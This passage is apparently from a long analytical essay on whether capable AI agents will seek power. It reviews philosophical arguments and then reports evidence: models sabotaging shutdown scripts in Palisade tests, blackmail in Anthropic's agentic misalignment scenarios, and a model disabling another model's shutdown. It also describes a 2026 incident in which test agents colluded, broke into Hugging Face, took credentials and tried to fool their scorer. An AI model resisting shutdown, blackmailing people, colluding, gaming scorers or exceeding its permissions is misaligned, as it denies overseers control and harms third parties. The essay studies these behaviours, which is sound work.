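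The problem becomes less serious as the most powerful option approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better for it, whatever its goals. In the example with four outcomes, the hard-to-please agent's expected utility would rise from 1/2 to 1. The easily pleased agent can already get 1 by ruling out the outcome it dislikes, so it would have no reason to give anything up for absolute power.

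Real agents will never have absolute power, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive, because a small change in the lotteries an agent can choose from makes only a small change to its expected utility. Tarsney expects this ability to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides.

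These two exceptions correspond to the satisfaction and the aversions to failure and to certain means that Carlsmith describes. The two philosophers use different arguments but agree that the case for expecting power-seeking is much stronger for an agent that could easily take over the world. If future AI agents live among many rivals, as people do, even the strongest may have no prospect of near-absolute power. Seeking power might then be risky and rule out a quiet, private life, and Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence would do relatively little to help us predict what such agents will do.

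Tarsney's results also do not show that an agent gains power by taking it from others. He imagines a group ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are too polite to object if someone suggests others. Each person could get any pizza they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the order at once. Power becomes partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. This would probably apply to people and an AI whose goals they disliked, but Tarsney leaves a formal treatment for later work. Turner and colleagues likewise wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

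### Direction and degree

The theorems best support a claim about the direction of agents' preferences. If we know nothing about an agent's goals and must treat all outcomes alike, we should expect it to prefer more power to less at least as often as the reverse, in the situations the theorems cover. Tarsney thinks this would hold even if agents could like or dislike seeking power for its own sake, because without information about an agent, we have no reason to think dislike more likely than liking. However, an agent with a strong enough dislike would be an exception to any guarantee.

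How likely an agent is to resist shutdown depends on what it would risk by resisting. In the four-outcome example, suppose that each outcome's value is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and that people intend to shut the agent down. If it resists successfully, it gets the best of the three other outcomes, and if it fails, it gets something worth 0. The probability that it resists is then three quarters of its chance of success. An agent sure of success resists in 75 per cent of cases, one with an even chance in 37.5 per cent, and one with a 10 per cent chance in 7.5 per cent. But if failure only means the shutdown that would have happened anyway, the agent loses nothing by trying, so it resists in 75 per cent of cases however small its chance of success.

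Tarsney thinks the most interesting next step would be to do calculations of this kind for an agent that has a limited chance of gaining power and would lose a lot if it failed. The difficulty is finding well-motivated assumptions about the agent's likely goals and the risks it would face. He adds that we may not need a precise estimate to decide whether to worry, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

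Clark's argument doesn't involve counting goals or assuming they are random. He argues that if an agent is committed to a goal and needs to keep running to achieve it, people's ability to switch it off or change the goal lowers its expected success, so the agent has some reason to weaken that ability. But Clark concedes to Gallow that showing this incentive exists, without showing how strong it is, doesn't predict what the agent will do. The agent may have easier ways to pursue its goal or stronger reasons to leave people in control.

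Someone with a weak prior can therefore accept every theorem here. To justify a strong prior, we would also have to assume that training leaves agents with goals that resemble random draws, or at least goals that give little weight to human control, and that power will be easy enough to gain that such agents will take it. The theorems cannot establish either assumption, because both depend on how people will build AI and what it will be able to do.

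## Whether capable AI agents pursue outcomes or follow trained habits

According to the theorems, an agent will avoid shutdown only if it cares about what happens later. In early 2026, readers of an online forum argued about whether capable AI will care about later outcomes, after Amodei had complained that pessimists imagine a model chasing a single goal.

One of Amodei's defenders compared two programming agents. The first, a consequentialist, looks for the actions that maximise the chance of the software getting written, and these could include taking over the world. The second has what the commenter called shaped cognition. It writes code because training has taught it to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over, and even agree that the logic is sound, without being motivated to act on it.

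The second agent hasn't overlooked anything, so more intelligence alone would not turn it into the first. The commenter claimed that the second agent would care about the argument only if training had shaped it to.

People both pursue outcomes and follow trained habits. Reaching the Moon requires reasoning back from the goal to the steps that lead there. But the commenter also cited research on expertise, which finds that novices are usually the ones who work everything out from consequences, while experts simply see the right move. Habits also contain small pieces of planning, and planners rely on habit to decide which plans to consider. Language models seem to act mostly from habit, so an AGI built by the same methods might too. The commenter added that this argument was not strong enough to justify the risk of building one.

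The critic who had started the exchange replied that it doesn't matter which kind of agent today's methods produce. He argued that consequentialism is powerful in itself, and that reasoning about incentives for power already works well in economics, biology and computer security. He thought people's failures at consequentialism in daily life were weak evidence, because failure has many causes, and that better evidence would come from settings with fierce competition and few limits on time or resources. He concluded that an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for what people want from it, and that if somebody built a strong one, somebody else could build a stronger one by not restraining it from seeking power. Another reader objected that no real thing optimises perfectly, and that we can't infer from a model's success in economics how far it applies elsewhere.

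The critic's claim was about which agents win in the end and the defender's was about what training will produce next, so both could be right. The critic accepted that current methods might not produce consequentialists for a while. His claim that useful AI must tend to seek power seems false for ordinary programming, where an agent can do excellent work without considering anything beyond the code. It is more plausible for work against opponents, such as fighting a war.

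### The coherence argument

Yudkowsky has a more exact reason for expecting consequentialists to win. It starts from expected utility, which is an average of how much an agent values the possible results of an action, weighted by how likely it thinks they are:

EU(*a*) = sum over all states *s* of [probability of *s* × utility of doing *a* in *s*]

If we measure utility in pounds, a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected utility of £3. According to the coherence argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants.

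Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of somebody who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Wherever they are, they will pay for a taxi to a city they prefer. If each ride costs $50, three rides bring them back to where they started with $150 less. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that many theorems support the same conclusion, and that anyone who avoids what he called "shooting yourself in the foot" will look like an agent with consistent utilities. He also expected strong enough optimisation to remove any waste that people could easily predict. On this view, even if training starts with a bundle of habits, pressure to stop wasting resources will make the system more like a maximiser.

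The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), found that none of the theorems people cite for this supports it. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them |
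| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will risk C for a high enough chance of A, but not if C is too likely |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of C instead |

The theorem isn't about losing money. Some of the other theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they either restrict only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. To reach a conclusion about AI, we need a separate argument that violating each axiom leaves an agent worse off.

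Thornley thinks this argument fails for completeness. If you had to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if somebody added a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg. An agent with a preferential gap does not have complete preferences.

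Such an agent could lose money by swapping the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it keeps the album. This policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

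A reader challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and pointed out that an AI could break the axioms in one trivial case and maximise expected utility in every other. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would lose out in at least one situation. He seems to be right to dispute it. The reader's point still matters in practice, because breaking the axioms only in a trivial case doesn't make an AI safer.

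Another philosopher, Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds the gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an outcome is so bad that an agent won't accept any chance of it in exchange for an improvement. The agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, another to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, and so on without end. This looks odd, but the agent gets a lower risk each time it pays, so nobody has shown that it must lose. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the argument for it works, at least for predicting what an AI will do.

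The gap at continuity matters for power-seeking because an agent that refused to accept any risk of disempowering people would violate that axiom. The refusal would hold the agent back if the agent understood it as a rule about its own actions. But if the agent wanted to make some catastrophe as unlikely as possible, whoever caused it, it could have a reason to take control of everyone who might cause one.

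Even if capable agents did maximise expected utility, we could conclude little about their behaviour from that. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, crediting Rohin Shah, explains that any sequence of actions is consistent with maximising some utility function, such as one that ranks that exact sequence highest. A passenger who pays for taxis that lead back to where they started may enjoy the rides, just as people willingly pay airlines to take them away and bring them home again. According to Riley Harris's summary of Bales's paper, Bales rejects the claim that we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do.

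So the second programming agent could be perfectly coherent. If it assigns a utility of 1 to working the way training taught it and 0 to anything else, it maximises expected utility every time it ignores the argument for taking over the world.

The argument still supports a conditional claim. If an agent already wants certain results in the world, and something penalises it whenever its actions work against one another, its behaviour will tend to become more consistent and effective. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* asserts such a force in its title and also sets out the objection. The force would sharpen the goals an agent already has, but it would not give an agent that writes code out of habit a goal about the future of the world.

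### Wrapper-minds

An agent can be coherent today and want something else next week. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022). He thought that writing on AI safety nearly always took a particular structure for granted, which he later named the wrapper-mind. He listed its assumptions:

- The AI has a single final goal.
- The goal is fixed, and nothing inside the AI will ever change it.
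- The outermost loop of the AI's thinking optimises for that goal, or the AI behaves as if it did.
- This loop decides which of the AI's abilities to use, and how.
- The abilities themselves optimise for other things, such as winning at chess, but they can't influence the final goal.

Nostalgebraist pointed out that the wrapper contributes none of a machine's skill. Wanting paperclips doesn't make a machine able to win at chess, so its skill has to come from the abilities inside the wrapper. Those abilities could presumably work just as well in a mind without one. He offered himself as an example. Yudkowsky had described a person who makes a chess move to win a tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives it to the supermarket for milk. Nostalgebraist agreed that people can plan across such different activities, but he didn't think one fixed goal directed all his planning. People's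 goals change, and they often welcome the change, yet humans still outpaced the other apes.

He cared about the answer because he thought wrapper-minds would inevitably be hard to align. An AI more like a person might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion. Such an AI might still replace humans as the dominant species, which he thought would be bad enough, but not a world-ending nightmare.

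In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, nostalgebraist accepted Bostrom's argument that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it, but said that this doesn't explain how the goal became fixed. A reply tried to explain this with the example of a werewolf whose shifting goals would become fixed. Alice wants one thing as a human and another at the full moon. Once she is capable enough, human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or her two selves might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, so that they don't waste effort undoing each other's work.

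The story works when the two selves want incompatible things and one can constrain the other. Most changes in what people want don't meet these conditions. Someone who is hungry at noon and sleepy at midnight doesn't try to abolish either state, because they can satisfy both. The pressure towards a fixed goal should therefore be strong in an agent whose aims conflict over lasting consequences, and weak in one that can pursue its aims at different times.

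Another commenter's objection matters more for power-seeking. They argued that a mind whose aims keep changing will still have most of the usual instrumental goals, since resources help with next week's aim too. This is plausible if the mind expects to have an aim next week and cares now whether it will achieve that aim. An agent that cares only about its present task has little use for power it would gain after the task is over.

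### Would single-minded agents win?

A reader who had followed the same community for about fifteen years admitted in another thread that he still didn't see why more capable agents should become more single-minded. He compared an agent that always wants more of something with one he called homeostatic, which has several drives, each of which switches on when something runs low and off when the agent has enough of it. For example, when the agent is low on water, it earns money, buys water and then stops.

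His best argument was that homeostatic agents are easier to trust, because you can tell roughly when one might betray you, such as when it is thirsty and you are standing in front of the water. A maximiser could cooperate for decades and then turn on you because it calculated that doing so would yield 0.01 per cent more paperclips in the distant future. To deal safely with somebody who only wanted to maximise the number of sand crabs in North America, you would need to understand a lot about sand crabs. If others prefer to trade with agents they can predict, homeostatic agents should do well. He thought he already dealt only with such agents, including his landlord, who wanted money for things like food and status and would probably stop letting the flat if he had enough of them. But he conceded that some corporations never seem to want money any less after making more of it.

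The best reply was that enemies can use predictability too. If outsiders know what sets off each drive, they can fake the signal. This may not matter for a tool under its owner's full control, but it would matter for an AI that has to win a war or protect people from organised propaganda. The original poster answered that maximisers have the same weakness, because an opponent can exploit any error in a maximiser's picture of the world. Predictability is still a serious objection when opponents are as capable as the agent and no court will punish them. Where agents meet repeatedly and can enforce their contracts, the argument from trust seems stronger.

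Another objector argued that an agent that also acts to make future shortages less likely is really a maximiser, while one that doesn't can't plan far enough ahead to be powerful. The poster replied with a third possibility, an agent that acts whenever it expects more than a 5 per cent chance of running out of water and stops once the chance falls to 4 per cent. This agent looks ahead and makes plans, but it has no reason to reduce the chance to 0.0001 per cent.

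Another objection was that training might produce some parts of a network that respond to present drives and others that favor particular outcomes in the distant future. When a decision matters only for its long-term effects, the second group alone would determine it. The poster asked how training would build that group, since training strengthens whatever earns reward, and parts that rarely affect the outcome would get little strengthening. The long-term parts also could not determine every decision unopposed. Most ways of gaining power involve doing something now, such as lying to an operator, and any part that works against lying would affect that decision too.

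### How safe is an imitator?

Trained habits can keep an AI safe only if the habits are good. Language models get most of their habits by imitating people, and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) argues that an advanced system that only imitates people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then let everyone die. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to imitate people accurately.

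Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Several of these involve a planner that forms inside the imitator and takes it over. For example, the system may have to simulate somebody planning in order to predict what people will do. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan a little lazily and don't use every resource within reach. Working out a plan also doesn't carry it out. If the simulated person decides to email a bank, the system has only written some values into its memory and has not sent an email.

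A subtler worry is that the inner planner has its own goal, imitates people well during training only so that training won't change it, and plans to take over once people deploy the system. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner's only useful job is to approve the imitation that another part of the network has produced, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or use its part of the network for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

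They also consider a model that comes to believe it is writing a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. The human author it imitates would not know how to take over the world, so the story would not contain a working plan.

Some people in history have tried to gain enormous power, and they may have stopped short of total control because they failed, not because they had enough. An AI that imitated an ambitious ruler very well, running much faster than a person and in millions of copies, would have opportunities that no ruler ever had. But even most tyrants want subjects, so the argument supports its conclusion about extinction better than any conclusion about power-seeking in general.

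The larger limitation is that Cohen and Hutter describe systems that only imitate people, and they say that other types of AI should worry us. Today's language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so how far the safety argument applies to them depends on how that later training affects the habits they learned from people.

### The sealed box

Byrnes thinks imitation can't reach superintelligence, and he explained why in a discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He asks us to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside and leaving them there for the equivalent of thousands of years. People invented writing, science and industry with no outside help, and he asks whether the models would make comparable progress.

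Byrnes sees two ways the models might store what they learn. They could keep textbooks of their discoveries in their working memory, but he thinks today's models cope badly with large amounts of complicated material unlike anything in their training. Or something could update the models themselves, in which case some mechanism has to select which new ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, Byrnes expects errors to pile up until the whole system breaks down. He concludes that the mechanism must select ideas by their results, which for him means consequentialism. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would shrink until everything in the box came from this selection.

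If each round of updating kept 99 per cent of the influence of human text, less than 1 per cent would remain after 500 rounds. But that influence need not shrink at all if whoever designs the box keeps mixing the original text back in, or keeps training the models to retain their character.

The commenter who had pressed Byrnes on imitation thought the example proved less than Byrnes claimed. He argued that people in the box would make progress by pursuing results, but would not become ruthless, because they have social instincts. In his view, models that fail in the box are therefore just imperfect imitators of people. He wondered whether a model could learn the process of invention itself by imitation, and whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes. But he was not reassured, because he thought that language models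 with reinforcement learning and perhaps better memory could probably succeed in the box, and that developers would be likely to make them ruthless by accident.

Byrnes's argument also conflates two things the box would have to select, scientific theories and plans. A theory has to fit the results of experiments, and it can do so whatever the motives of the model that proposed it. But selecting plans that succeed also rewards any motive that helps them succeed. Yudkowsky, arguing for pessimism, makes the related point that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not a bad goal that happened to do well in training. This suggests that a box could accumulate a great deal of true science without pushing the models in it towards any particular goal. The box becomes more dangerous as the models have to compete with one another for the means to do the science.

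### How much reinforcement learning adds

The box describes the far future, but a smaller version of the question applies to existing models. If nearly all of a model's ability comes from imitating text, its behaviour should mostly follow habits in that text, but if much of its ability comes from reinforcement learning, more of its behaviour comes from whatever succeeded in training.

Byrnes cites three 2025 papers (Karan and Du; Venhoff et al.; Yue et al.) that play down how much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks contributes. He also cites an essay by Beren Millidge, who attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. Byrnes says his own low estimate is not obvious, and findings about models from 2025 or earlier may not hold for those of late 2026.

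One way to measure what reinforcement learning contributes is to let a model trained only on text try a problem many times. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a difficult proof on each attempt, and so about a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 3,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 30 per cent, it has only made a rare success common. If the trained model instead solves problems that the earlier one never solves in any feasible number of attempts, reinforcement learning has created a new ability.

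This test would help settle where abilities come from, but it could mislead us about motives. A model that has learned from human text can produce cheating and manipulation as well as proofs. If it cheats once in a thousand attempts and cheating earns reward, training will make cheating common, as it did with proofs, even though every step was already in the text. Training can therefore change a model's character a lot while adding little to its abilities.

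### Findings that would favour each side

The most direct evidence would come from agents whose usual method has stopped working. For example, a programming agent might be given a task that it can't finish with the permissions it has, but could finish by an unauthorised route that no human example in its training would suggest. An agent that follows trained habits should stop, ask for help or try the usual workarounds, while a consequentialist should look for the unauthorised route and take it. If more capable agents find such routes more often, even when told not to, that would favour the pessimists. Routes that people often take would be less informative, because an agent that imitates people might take them too.

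Researchers could also compare the aims a model seems to pursue in unrelated tasks. If it is becoming a wrapper-mind, the same aim should start to appear when it writes code, gives advice and negotiates, and it should resist attempts to change that aim. If nostalgebraist is right that capable minds don't need to be wrapper-minds, the model's aims should continue to depend on the situation even as its plans get longer.

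Testing Byrnes's prediction about dilution would require a series of models that differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they have had. He would expect kindness and honesty to weaken as the amount grows, especially where raters can't see what the model is doing. It would be evidence against his prediction if a model stayed kind and honest through a hundred times as much of this training, including in tests that it did not recognise as tests.

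Developers could build a small version of the box by cutting a group of models off from new human data for some months and asking outside experts to judge what they had invented. If the models achieved little, that would support Byrnes's view of the limits of imitation but leave his view of ruthlessness untested. If they opened up a new field of research, experts could test the second view by checking whether the models still dealt honestly with one another and with the people outside.

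## What AI systems have done in tests and incidents

Resistance to shutdown is the easiest instrumental goal to test, because researchers can tell a model they are about to switch it off and watch what it does. Most of these tests date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test of their hacking skills, which gave investigators far more behaviour to study.

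### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which presented Palisade's first results, reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Those runs included no instruction to accept shutdown, so Palisade added one: "allow yourself to be shut down". Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs.

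Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. The rates varied greatly between models and changed with the wording of the prompt. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it came in the user's message. Self-preservation does not easily explain this difference, because it would give a model the same reason to resist wherever the instruction appeared.

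In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation for the resistance to shutdown. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. Once the prompt said that accepting shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

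Palisade had tried a similar prompt, quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, which told models to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to put this above any other instruction. Resistance mostly fell, but o3 and Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade's researchers said that unclear instructions and a survival drive could not be the whole explanation. Unclear instructions seem to account for Gemini's behaviour but not for Grok 4's. The four-point rise could be chance, but if Grok 4 had merely misunderstood its priorities, it should have resisted much less.

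One participant in the debate distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence from a general kind. In the narrow kind, a model avoids being switched off because it can't finish its assigned task once it is off. In the general kind, training has left it inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow kind, together with ordinary obedience, fully explained the shutdown results.

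Another participant replied that the narrow kind follows the same logic that would make an agent with any goal of its own protect itself. He wanted to see the test repeated on a model whose goal came from further training instead of from the prompt. He also doubted that the original instructions were very unclear, since a person asked to take a maths quiz and told to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it would not hide the pen. His point about the logic is sound, but these tests did not examine whether models acquire lasting goals of their own.

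*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes three claims that the tests might support. The weakest is that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. A stronger one is that some future systems probably will too, unless developers intervene substantially. The strongest is that some of those systems will resist even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper notes that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

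The results support the mildest claim well and the middle one somewhat. The strongest claim needs much more evidence, because a model that disables a script to finish a quiz harms nobody. In terms of Carlsmith's inequality, this behavior shows that the model has little aversion to disobeying an instruction, but not how averse it would be to causing a catastrophe.

### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

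In Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" study, the source of the blackmail results mentioned earlier, researchers gave models considerable autonomy in a fictional company and put obstacles in the way of their goals. According to a version of Anthropic's account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested were willing at least sometimes to do harmful things, such as blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, acts that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory at the time.

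Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, with no conflict over their goals. That behavior is hard to explain as confusion about which of two instructions takes priority. But the scenarios were artificial, and a model may blackmail a fictional employee because blackmail seems like the expected next step in the story.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when another Google DeepMind team removed language from safety tests that stressed the importance of the model's goal. The team added that companies almost never use such language in real prompts. This is good evidence that those models had no strong tendency to preserve themselves in ordinary conditions. It is less reassuring about models that acquire a strong goal in some other way, since stressing a goal in the prompt may have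 a similar effect to training a model to pursue it.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz then tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown, using prompts that did not mention the importance of finishing a task. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of friendly interactions.

This result fits neither explanation very well. Saving another model did not help Gemini with any task, so it was not confusing two instructions. Instrumental convergence would predict a gain in power, but Gemini gained no obvious power of its own. Friendly dealings played a part, which suggests something closer to loyalty, and the model could have learned that from human text. This favours Amodei's view that models have many humanlike motives, though such a motive could still lead a group of models to resist people together.

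### Whether errors become more coherent

A model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend should go wrong in the same direction again and again, while a merely confused model should go wrong in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these happens. The study came from Anthropic and several partners, and it splits a model's error into two parts:

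error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times, and the right answer is A. If it picks C every time, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered among B, C and D, much of the error is variance. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 when all the error is bias to 1 when all of it is variance.

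Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since superseded. They used science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would object to disconnection. They usually took at least 30 samples per question.

Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only have reflected difficulty, since harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, even though both groups were about equally accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample, which is hard to reconcile with a stable preference for staying on.

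Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, or combining several answers, made errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI may sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

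Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance. A larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent, although the larger model's behaviour varies less. In this example bias, the consistent part of the error, shrinks faster than variance. That is encouraging, but bias here measures wrong answers, not wrong aims. An agent could pursue one bad aim by a different route each time and produce very varied results.

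The study is therefore evidence against the idea that more thinking automatically makes a model a single-minded agent. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for days and can correct their own mistakes, since repeated checking might remove much of the variance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which requires an agent to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full capabilities, and it intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available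 to the public.

Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

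Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to break into using the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when they had more room to reason.

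Early reports said the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for anything that would help them pass. A Hugging Face employee thought the agent he had traced was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

METR found that many agents already had the right answer, but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The table shows the reasons METR found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

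| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

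METR judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference is smaller than it seems, because most agents mentioned both motives and METR often found them hard to tell apart.

These figures are rough. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons and did not have time to check its work closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives a model's actions.

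The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had found its answer, so agents with the right answer could have passed by submitting it, and the attack did not raise their scores.

### Power, a score, or both

These agents did seek power. They obtained internet access, other people's credentials and administrator control over some of Hugging Face's machines, none of which OpenAI had intended. They did so mainly as a means to a score, as instrumental convergence predicts.

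Some of the agents began to act in ways only loosely linked to the score. OpenAI says that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. This behavior resembles the general drive to acquire resources that Omohundro expected, but it also resembles people following a crowd, since a careful consequentialist would have asked what the attack was likely to achieve. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

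The agents did not prioritize their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs early, hoping other agents would learn something about the scorer. Often they believed they had already failed their own task and had little to lose, but METR also found agents that gave up a real chance of success to help the rest. In Palisade's test, o3 did the opposite. The METR agents' behavior fits Bostrom's remark that software need not care about any particular copy of itself, and it means that a test for self-preservation could miss agents that are dangerous as a group.

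If agents can pass their work on to others, this also weakens Carlsmith's point that an agent with little time has little use for power. The agent that set up the main message board gave its notes to a second agent with the same task and much more time. That agent then directed hundreds of others. By handing over work like this, a series of short-lived agents can carry out a project that none of them could finish alone.

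The agents had some aversion to harmful means, but it was weak. They often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, yet over 90 per cent of those active on the board by then joined in. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered telling a person, and no agent did. Some agents refused to take part, however, and when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation and the first gave up the idea. Agents willing to break into a company's servers would not send a misleading email. Such uneven scruples look more like trained habits than the reasoning of an agent that weighs every action by its results.

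OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated and probed the systems around them, and sometimes earned reward for it. They also learned to work with other agents, and then did so without permission. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the rate of such intrusions more than a hundredfold.

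People with a weak prior can take this incident as support, because specific facts about training and circumstances explain what happened. OpenAI called it an "outlier scenario", which needed impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents together. But none of these conditions is unusual, since companies want agents that persist and cooperate, and ordinary work includes many tasks that cannot be done as specified. The incident therefore weakens the claim that a power-seeking AI would need a strange goal, and supports the claim that training makes a large difference.

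It also comes close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which an agent can finish its task only by a route its instructions forbid. The agents looked for forbidden routes and took them, as the pessimists would predict. But human hackers use many of the same methods, and training had already rewarded similar behaviour, so this doesn't show that the agents arrived at the plan purely by reasoning about its consequences.

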